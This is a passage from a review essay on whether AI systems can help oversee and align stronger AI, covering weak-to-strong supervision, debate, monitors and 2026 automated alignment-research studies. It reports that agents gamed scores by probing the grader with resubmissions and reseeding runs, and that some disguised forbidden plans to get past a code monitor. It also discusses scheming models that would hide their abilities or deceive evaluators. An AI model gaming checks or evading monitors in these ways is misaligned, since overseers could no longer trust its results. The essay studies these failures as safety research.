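General capability may also be a poor guide to how well a model oversees. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine language models as monitors. Each read a single transcript and judged whether an assistant had given a user someone else's personal data. In the easiest version, the leaked item was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models averaged 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. More capable models did not do detectably better, though a sample of nine could reveal only a large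 effect. In a separate comparison on this version, telling the models what to check raised their average from 59% to 84%. The task was narrow, but the results suggest that developers could improve a Guard by giving it a better procedure, without waiting for a more capable model.

Xu also states a limit on how accurately any monitor can judge a single transcript. If safe and unsafe behaviour are equally common, the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½*V*, where *V* measures how different the two kinds of transcript are, from 0 if identical to 1 if they never overlap. If *V* is 0.2, no monitor, however capable, can exceed 60%. A Guard's skill may therefore level off because the transcript contains too little evidence. This limit especially matters for scheming, which a monitor may be able to detect only by comparing watched with unwatched behaviour. Xu's monitors reached 90% when they had a second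 run and an explicit rule for comparing it with the first, but stayed at chance when they had to imagine the second run.

### Chains that allow for repair

In the model of Engels and colleagues, one failure ends the chain, but developers who noticed a failed step in time could keep the new system out of use and try again. *Grounded Scaling* gives the chance that a step succeeds within *r* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*, where *p* is now the chance of success at each attempt. With two attempts at each step, the earlier two-step chain would succeed 76% of the time, up from 41%. This formula holds only if developers notice every failure. If they noticed only half, the chain would succeed 57% of the time.

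Later models treat alignment as something that can gradually decline and recover. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), alignment decays as the gap grows between what AI agents can optimise and what people can check, and human effort restores it. In the model, using AI to verify AI speeds up the decay. This would count against bootstrapping, but it follows from the paper's assumption that AI verification multiplies the rate of drift by a number much larger than 1.

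*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) instead derives a risk from selection. In its model, AI systems design their successors, and people decide which systems get computing power. If deceiving the evaluators wins a system more resources than its usefulness alone would, the surviving lines of systems become both useful and deceptive. The proof assumes a limit on how successful any system can be and a minimum chance that each system leaves descendants that remain just like it. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests rather than human judgement, which would help only with tasks where success is clearly defined.

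David Johnston's model, in EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* (2026), is the most detailed attempt to include repair. Johnston divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. In the model, uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee and tends to reproduce itself in them. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident. Developers find part of the uncooperative work through monitoring and fix part of what they find, while uncooperative systems develop ways to avoid detection.

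Johnston starts with 5% of the labour uncooperative. He bases this on an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5% and a rough guess that monitoring finds half of all misbehaviour. With his central settings, the uncooperative share rises to about 25% and then levels off, as errors do in the simple case where *k* is less than 1. Tripling the effort on monitoring would keep the share below 10%, the somewhat arbitrary line above which Johnston calls a future high-risk. Faster repair has less effect. Even extremely fast repair leaves about 8%, because developers cannot fix what they have not found.

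In this model, people lose control gradually rather than at any particular handover. The share crosses 10% roughly 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, but that earlier point is not a turning point. The change is gradual partly because the model's settings are held constant, and Johnston warns that the model handles sudden losses of control poorly. A 25% share does not mean a 25% chance of catastrophe.

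The result depends heavily on the assumption that all observed misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems. Johnston says this is not true today but expects it to become closer to the truth. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. He also varied seven uncertain settings, and the share stayed below 10% in 35% of the resulting futures, though this figure depends on the ranges he chose.

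Observed misbehaviour would give developers in such a world some warning. Of the simulated futures in which it was no higher than today's when AI labour matched human labour, 60% ended below the 10% line, compared with 29% of those in which it was higher. But for every future that ended well, there was another that ended badly even though its observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the first's.

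## Experiments in which weaker supervisors train or judge stronger systems

Estimates for a long chain of overseers depend on how well supervision works at a single step. Nobody can directly test the most important step, in which people supervise a system that is better than they are at nearly everything, because nobody would know the right answers. Researchers therefore study the same problem at a lower level of ability. A small model or a non-expert stands in for humanity, a more capable model stands in for the future system, and the experimenters know the right answers but keep them from the supervisor. The supervisor trains the stronger system in some experiments and judges its answers in others.

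### Training GPT-4 on a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, set the pattern for the training experiments in 2023. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To find the best score the student could have reached, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered is

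PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best possible score − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that scores lower than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pre-train as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense and other subjects, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When the task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered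 about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller.

The third result matters most for alignment, because reward models in RLHF predict human preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to systems far more capable than people. They could not explain why the results on the language questions were so much better.

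One problem was that students learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language questions, but finding that point requires the correct answers, which a real supervisor would not have.

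Larger students, however, copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. This is encouraging because the theory of weak-to-strong generalization allows that a more capable student might fit its supervisor's mistakes more closely. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students.

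Burns and colleagues also tested bootstrapping, in which a small model trained a slightly larger one, which trained another, which trained the largest. On chess this clearly beat having the small model label examples for the largest directly. It helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on the preference task. They point out that chess was the only task on which students recovered less as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so smaller steps had the most to offer there. Adding more steps cannot help much where even a small step recovers little. The preference result is a problem for a chain of supervision, because that task is the closest of the three to the judgements the chain would depend on.

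### What the strong model already knows

A weak supervisor can't teach a student a concept that the supervisor lacks. Researchers hope that the student already has the relevant concept from pre-training, and that the labels only have to identify it. For example, a model that can write complicated code may already represent whether the code does what the user asked for.

Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this using linear probes, simple classifiers used to detect a concept in a model's internal activity. A probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on a selection of the language tasks, compared with 82% for training the whole model on correct labels. When they first trained the model on weak labels and then fitted the probe with correct ones, the probe reached 78%, so training on the weak labels had made the right answer easier to find inside the model even though some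 of those labels were wrong.

Yao and colleagues tested partly trained models, using 154 saved versions of one seven-billion-parameter model and 317 of another. They trained each version on preference labels from a one-billion-parameter model. About the first 15 versions of the first model failed to beat this supervisor. Later versions did increasingly well and then levelled off. The accuracy with which a linear probe could read the concept from a version before this training predicted its success better than its overall skill at predicting text did. In one set of tests, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in success.

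This suggests that weak supervision can make a model honest only if the model has separate concepts of honesty and of what a rater would consider honest, and the labels fit the concept of honesty better. If raters are often wrong in predictable ways, their labels would better fit the concept of what a rater would consider honest.

*Trust Functions* (2026) used a small set of correct answers to train a filter that predicts, from the weak supervisor's internal activity, which of its labels are right. For example, if a supervisor labels 1,000 examples and gets 700 right, and the filter keeps 90% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones, the student learns from 690 labels, of which 91% are correct. On multiple-choice questions, maths problems and chess puzzles, students trained on filtered labels did about as well as students trained on correct ones. Each student could also serve as the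 next teacher, and the results kept improving with each round.

This is better evidence for bootstrapping than the earlier chess result, but it comes from crisp tasks, where somebody can supply the trusted answers. The filter also needs access to the supervisor's internal activity. Human supervisors could report their confidence instead, but people are often confident about the mistakes they share.

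### Supervisors out of their depth

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels examples much like those it learned from, but people overseeing advanced AI would have to judge unfamiliar things. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist reading scans from a machine they have never used. They had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a much stronger student, a vision model called DINO. On ordinary photographs, AlexNet scored 54.9%. DINO scored 66.8% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.5% when trained on correct ones, a PGR of about 0.61. They then distorted the photographs in 19 different ways without training AlexNet on the distorted versions. For 11 of the 19 distortions, the student did worse than AlexNet.

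Naturally occurring changes in the data did similar harm. On pictures from wildlife cameras in new locations, the student scored 46.8%, only three points more than its supervisor, although the same model reached 94.8% when trained on correct labels. On medical images from a new hospital, it beat its supervisor by one point out of a possible 31. On satellite images from a different period, it did slightly worse than its supervisor.

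Weak supervision on unfamiliar material worked better for text than for images. When a model trained on an Indian medical exam supervised a much larger one on an American exam, the student recovered about 18% of the gap. When a model that had learned to judge helpfulness labelled answers for harmlessness, the student recovered 22%. A student whose supervisor had learned to judge harmlessness recovered about the same share from a third as much data. A weak supervisor can therefore still help on unfamiliar material, but the image results show that the student can get worse with no sign of it during training.

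Jeon and colleagues reduced the problem by using several supervisors. Their student starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. On the three natural image shifts, using three supervisors raised the average PGR from 2% to 16%. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, even though it never saw a correct label. But the supervisors in the main tests differed only in the random starting point of their training. If they had all made the same mistake, the student would have started by learning it, and the same would happen with human raters who share a bias.

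Their results also show that a higher PGR doesn't always mean a larger improvement. On one set of product reviews, the method recovered 75% of the gap, but the gap was only four percentage points, so the student gained three. On the wildlife pictures, a version with more supervisors recovered 22% of the gap, and the student gained nearly 12 points.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a more specific weakness, which is reliance on misleading correlations. For example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can do well by using the background but fail on a cow in a desert. Liu and colleagues trained supervisors on data in which such exceptions were rare, and had them label images for stronger students. They used five vision models and four sets of images, one of which pairs birds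 with typical and untypical backgrounds.

Students gained most over a biased supervisor when exceptions were as rare in their images as in the supervisor's, and gained less as their images became more balanced. A likely reason is that the supervisor labels exceptions badly, so adding more of them gives the student more bad labels. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical analysis, the damage grows with the square of the difference between the two shares of exceptions, and if the difference is large enough, unlimited data will not make up for it.

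Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a method that tolerates some wrong labels, improved accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. With a biased supervisor, this worked partly by dropping many of the exceptions, which is less reassuring when the exceptions are what matters. People mostly see a model's routine behaviour and very rarely see it in situations where it could do serious harm. Collecting more examples of those situations may not help until the supervisors get better at judging them.

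### Copying the teacher or what it learned

A teacher that is weaker overall may still have learned something that its student hasn't. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a small model whose score on a maths competition had risen from 28.5% to 51.3% through reinforcement learning. They wanted to pass this improvement on to a larger model that already scored 56.7%, but when they trained the larger model to match the small one's outputs, its score fell to about 50%.

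They then tried transferring only what reinforcement learning had changed. Their method compares versions of the small model from before and after that training. For each word or part of a word it writes, the larger model gets a reward equal to the logarithm of the later version's probability for that word minus the logarithm of the earlier version's. The reward is about 0.69 if the training doubled the probability, about −0.69 if it halved the probability, and zero if it made no difference. With this method, the larger model's score rose to 63.1%, and another student's score rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

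Plain imitation had passed on the small model's limitations along with what it had learned, and the subtraction removed much of what was not newly learned. In the earlier simple model of error, *k* depends partly on what developers choose to transfer from one model to the next.

But the small, weak model in this experiment had good supervision, because it learned from maths problems whose answers a program could check. If it had learned from human ratings, the subtraction would have kept any bias in those ratings, because the bias would also have been part of what training changed.

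### Non-experts, critics and debaters

The judging experiments grew out of sandwiching, an approach the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than some non-experts but worse than experts. Those non-experts try to get good answers with the model's help, and researchers use the experts' answers to check whether they succeeded.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had participants answer difficult exam questions and questions about long texts while chatting with an unreliable language model. The participants did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. They suggested that some of the participants' success may have come simply from answering when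 they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. That works as long as people know things that the model doesn't, which will be true of fewer and fewer subjects.

Other researchers gave human judges criticisms written by a model. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that such criticisms helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. When the code contained naturally occurring mistakes made by a model, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real bugs.

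A critic can be less capable than the system it criticises. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model of four billion parameters to read records of other AI agents' work and identify where that work went wrong. They tested it on teams of agents that all ran on the same larger model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the small critic raised a team's score on chemistry problems from 61.0% to 71.4%, while self-review by Claude raised it only to 63.4%. On the 2025 edition of a maths competition, the critic raised the score from 26.7% to 46.6%, while self-review lowered it to 16.7%. On the 2024 edition, the critic made no difference. Each edition has only 30 problems, so the maths scores are imprecise. The critic had learned from tasks with known outcomes, and the agents it advised had no reason to mislead it.

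In a debate, each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors to the judge. In 2023 Michael and colleagues had people debate the answers to questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

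Khan and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2024 with language models as the debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. Supporters of debate had hoped for this result, because it suggests that having an opponent can make a system's growing skill help the judge.

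In both experiments, though, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and a quotation can settle many questions about a text. Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in 2024, with weak models judging stronger ones. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks such as maths and logic questions, where the judge saw everything but was less capable than the debaters, debate was sometimes better and sometimes worse than having the judge answer alone. Oversight of very capable AI would often resemble those tasks, since people may have all the relevant records and still not understand them.

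Engels, Baek and colleagues found that more capable models are better judges of debates but hardly better debaters. This finding has a similar weakness. Recchia and colleagues note that the questions did not get harder as the judges became more capable. The more capable judges may have done better because they already knew more of the answers, rather than because they followed the arguments better.

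### Judges who already know the model's answer

Debate can easily outperform an adviser that is wrong half the time, because a judge who always believes that adviser will be right only half the time. Real models are usually right, and people know it. Recchia and colleagues therefore used a stricter comparison called open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it actually favours. Their participants knew that the model was right most of the time, but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 75%.

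The first experiment had 192 online participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language that few people know. They gave a first answer alone and then questioned a language model for as long as they liked. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always agreeing with the model.

Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers, a sort of one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it made them less inclined to follow the model, and they did better on questions it got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found something similar with models as judges, although their judges did worse when the model was right.

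Whether this counts as success depends on what the oversight is for. If a model is right 99% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer also scores 99% but catches no errors. As models improve, overall accuracy becomes a worse measure of whether a judge can catch the remaining mistakes. For a safety assessment, a method that catches more mistakes would be worth having even if it also raised some false alarms.

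Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 cases in which a participant was right about a question that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of them, the model had given the correct answer this time. In another 40, participants had made progress by testing the model in different ways, often until it contradicted itself. This takes skill, but a more capable system might be consistently wrong, and a deceptive one would avoid contradicting itself.

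The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The 106 participants were paid freelancers who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and could spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check the answer. Participants with the lists were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, so the lists did not help. Domain experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

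The research made participants more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers, apparently because they treated every true detail they could confirm as support for its conclusion. This happened even when they could earn a bonus for each correct answer. Ten other people answered the questions without AI help and scored 73% on average. Two scored 88% and 90%, better than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but their results suggest that 20 minutes of research was enough to do considerably better, and that seeing GPT-4's answer first may have kept some people from doing that well.

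In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. The methods they tested themselves were very simple, so their results are not strong evidence against full debates or well-trained critics. But the high accuracies in the debate trials are not yet evidence that judges would do better with debate than by trusting a good model. People assessing whether a new model is safe will usually know which conclusion the model supports and which one their employer would prefer. As a precaution, they could record their own view before they see the model's.

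### What the stand-in leaves out

A small model is an imperfect substitute for a human supervisor, and Burns and colleagues worried most that a strong model would find human errors easier to imitate. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a very capable one could predict what a human supervisor would say, mistakes included. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting a smaller model's mistakes, which may be why it copied relatively few of them. In further tests with artificial errors, strong models generalised less well when the errors were easy to imitate. The experiments may therefore make weak supervision look more effective than it would be with human supervisors. As one check, Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise today's best models.

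The second difference is that people had already written down much of what the students needed to know. GPT-4's training data probably included many questions like those in the tests, along with good answers. With only five correct examples in its instructions, GPT-4 did about as well on many of the language tasks as it did after training. Nobody has written good answers to questions that are beyond human ability, so a future model's knowledge of them may be harder to draw out. The experiments with AlexNet and DINO are some evidence that the approach can work despite this problem. DINO's pre-training used no image labels, yet it did much better than AlexNet on ordinary photographs.

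In their preference experiments, Burns and colleagues measured how accurately a student model predicted people's preferences. They did not use the student as a reward model, so they did not test whether RLHF would exploit its remaining errors. Jeon and colleagues did train a chat model on a weaker model's preferences. With a single supervisor, the chat model recovered between 22% and 41% of the gap, depending on the data, but GPT-4o, another AI model, judged the final answers.

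The students in all these experiments also had no apparent reason to hold anything back. A scheming student might predict its supervisor's answers and repeat them instead of giving its own better ones. An experimenter with the right answers would see a low PGR, but a developer without them would see only that the student agreed with its supervisor. In the debate trials, the side defending a wrong answer was following instructions. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, argues that a fair test of oversight should compare it with a model trained to be convincing, whichever answer it chooses. The model in Recchia and colleagues' experiments had no such training, and their methods still failed to beat it.

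Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against the right answers many times as they worked, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for a final test. The best method differed by task. Rewarding confidence worked best on the language questions, using intermediate models worked best on chess, and an extra round of training on ChatGPT conversations worked best for preferences. A poor choice of method can make results worse. In Jeon and colleagues' tests on product reviews, one way of combining several supervisors left every student worse than a single supervisor.

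Developers supervising a system beyond human ability would have to choose a method by its score on easier tasks that people can still check, and hope that it also works on harder tasks, where they could not score it. AI agents can now search for such methods far faster than people can, but they also need scores to compare the methods they try.

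## Experiments in which AI systems do alignment research

The most direct way to learn whether AI systems can help with alignment is to have them do alignment research and compare their results with those of human researchers. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme ran three such studies in 2026. In two of them, AI agents invented training methods and a program scored each attempt. In the third, models judged which of two research proposals was better, and the researchers could check these judgments only against expert opinion.

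### Nine agents and a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong generalization. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, which kept each training run under two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. On this kind of task, the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments had usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

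Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Each agent had its own isolated workspace and shared its findings with the others on a forum. The workspaces did not contain the correct labels, so an agent had to send its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their best score was almost three times the human one instead of more than four times. A fixed workflow also made the results worse. Agents that could plan their own work ran small experiments to test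 an idea before starting a full training run.

Some of the resulting methods are simple. One trains the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and it scored 0.68. Another, which scored 0.93, works partly by rewarding the student for confident judgements that stay the same when two answers are swapped, since a good judge should prefer the same answer whichever comes first. This requires no correct labels. The researchers had expected many of the agents' directions to fail. They found that understanding and checking the methods took far less time than inventing them would have, which is what supporters of bootstrapping hope for.

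The comparison with humans is less one-sided than it looks from the scores. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents had about seven times as many hours. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so the test data guided their search. Some of the agents' 0.97 score probably comes from choosing methods that happened to suit that data.

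Results on other tasks are better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods to checking maths answers and checking code, changing only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

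The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. This method had earlier scored 0.78, and the best method, which had scored 0.97, remains untested at that scale. They suspect that they asked Sonnet 4 for its preferences in too simple a way. They also accept another explanation, which is that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work on.

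### How the agents cheated

Besides always choosing the most common answer to a maths problem, the agents found several other ways to raise the score without making progress on supervision. The researchers had predicted none of them.

Some of these tricks used patterns in the data. On the coding task, agents sorted programs by which AI model seemed to have written them and learned which groups were usually correct. They also ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both teacher and student unnecessary. Other tricks exploited the scoring. An agent could train many copies of a model from different random starting points and build on whichever scored highest by chance. It could also change a single prediction and resubmit the whole set to see whether the score went up, which would mean the new prediction was right. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

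Blocking one trick led the agents to find another. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of research. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still cheated. Harder test questions did not expose the shortcuts in the maths and coding data, because the same patterns held in the harder questions. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

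Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught and recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. Inspection was fairly easy in this experiment because anyone who reads the code can see when a method never uses the weak teacher's labels and so cannot be learning from that teacher. Reading the code would not reveal that an agent had learned which arguments reviewers find convincing. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify, and suggest training agents to make their work easier to follow.

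### Ten alignment failures

A higher PGR does not in itself make any model safer. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a more practical test, in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. These included deception, hallucination, seeking power, revealing private information, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The models they tried to fix were small, with two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

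Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and combined the shares by taking their geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third, the ordinary average is about 57%, while the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on one of them, its total score is zero. An agent therefore gains little by doing very well on one benchmark and neglecting another.

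Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to prevent the earlier kind of cheating. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and never saw the test questions. Before training began, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected anything that broke the rules. Agents could not use the benchmarks' own data, train the small model to copy a stronger one, or change their explanation of a method after seeing its results.

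According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also tested the methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the response. The new methods did better than no extra training on almost every failure. Petri is the cleanest of these tests, because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to examine further. An agent that worked on only one benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over to others.

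The methods that produced these gains also made the models worse at following instructions, and the safeguards mostly missed this. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly lowered the model's score on any of three general tests, but with only 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to count. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but drops in all ten runs almost certainly aren't. An agent that can lower a score by ten points without penalty can trade some usefulness for safety, even unintentionally.

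The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models.

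### The comparison with 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to design a method, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

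The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents could do so all day. The human score therefore measures how well people can guess what will work, and Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents also benefit from selection, because their score is the best of about 150 methods and the human score is the best of about four. Even if all the methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the highest of four only about one.

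On deception, the size of the agents' advantage depends on which human score they are compared with. In Anthropic's chart, the agents closed 85% of the gap and six researchers closed 20%, but the 20% is an average of the researchers' proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of those proposals.

In both the April and August experiments, people chose the problem, decided what would count as success, built the tests and looked for cheating. Jack Clark left out this work when he wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role people played in the April experiment. In the August experiment, people did not seem to be needed even to propose directions. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well.

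The agents mostly relied on published research directions and did not need new ones. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is a known technique. For power seeking, 95% used a standard way of training on preferences. When the researchers required more originality, the resulting method did much better in the Petri audit for power seeking but worse in the one for sycophancy. Most of the success came from refining known methods over many attempts. Such refinement is useful and makes up much of alignment research, but it is not yet evidence that agents can discover a general alignment method.

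### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The study also included an experiment much closer to bootstrapping, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and Sonnet 5 scores 156. The early version had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

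In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in the Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

This is probably the best direct evidence that one generation of AI models could help to align the next. But the capability gap was tiny, and Sonnet 5 did not have to judge whether its successor was safe, because the audit was used for that. Sonnet 5 used the same audit to guide its search, so the 65% is a score on the measure it was trying to raise. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a more cautiously titled version of the study, warns that the result does not apply to alignment overall, since the researchers measured only ten failures. They also did not check whether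 the improvements would survive the further reinforcement learning on other tasks that a developer would normally want to do. However, they rejected any training data that made the model more likely to notice that it was being audited, which removes one easy way for a model to look better than it is.

Agents can fix only failures that somebody has found a way to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, including some that were harmless in weaker models but could be dangerous in stronger ones. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. In the time a few experiments of that length would take, an agent could try hundreds of ideas that each take 30 minutes to test. They therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

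### Choosing between research proposals

Alignment researchers have to decide which failures to study and which experiments are worth running. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make these choices. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, in groups of three that answered the same question. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a scheming model might invent and that nobody had designed tests for. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

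At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, another who had not discussed it with them shared that preference only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% when the first researcher was very confident, but otherwise stayed close to chance. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal. More often, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems would behave or gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality.

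To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a very confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Of the 19 models they tested, only Anthropic's Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly, scoring 60%. The lowest score was about 41%.

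With 92 pairs, the uncertainty on each score is about ten percentage points either way. If all 19 models had been guessing, the best could easily have scored close to 60% by luck. Fable 5 may not have just been lucky, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning. It also improved by the same amount with more reasoning when it scored proposals one at a time. None of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested this way improved in both formats.

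General capability does not seem to guarantee this kind of judgement. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this test. Baig and colleagues caution that the test has too few pairs to rank models with much confidence.

Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. On the remaining 18 pairs, models improved by 17 points when the researchers removed the question.

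The human score comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models had not, and it covers pairs chosen because one researcher had a strong preference. Even so, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The test also measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred experiment would have taught anyone more, and researchers could agree 77% of the time while sharing a poor view of what matters.

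### Approving flawed plans

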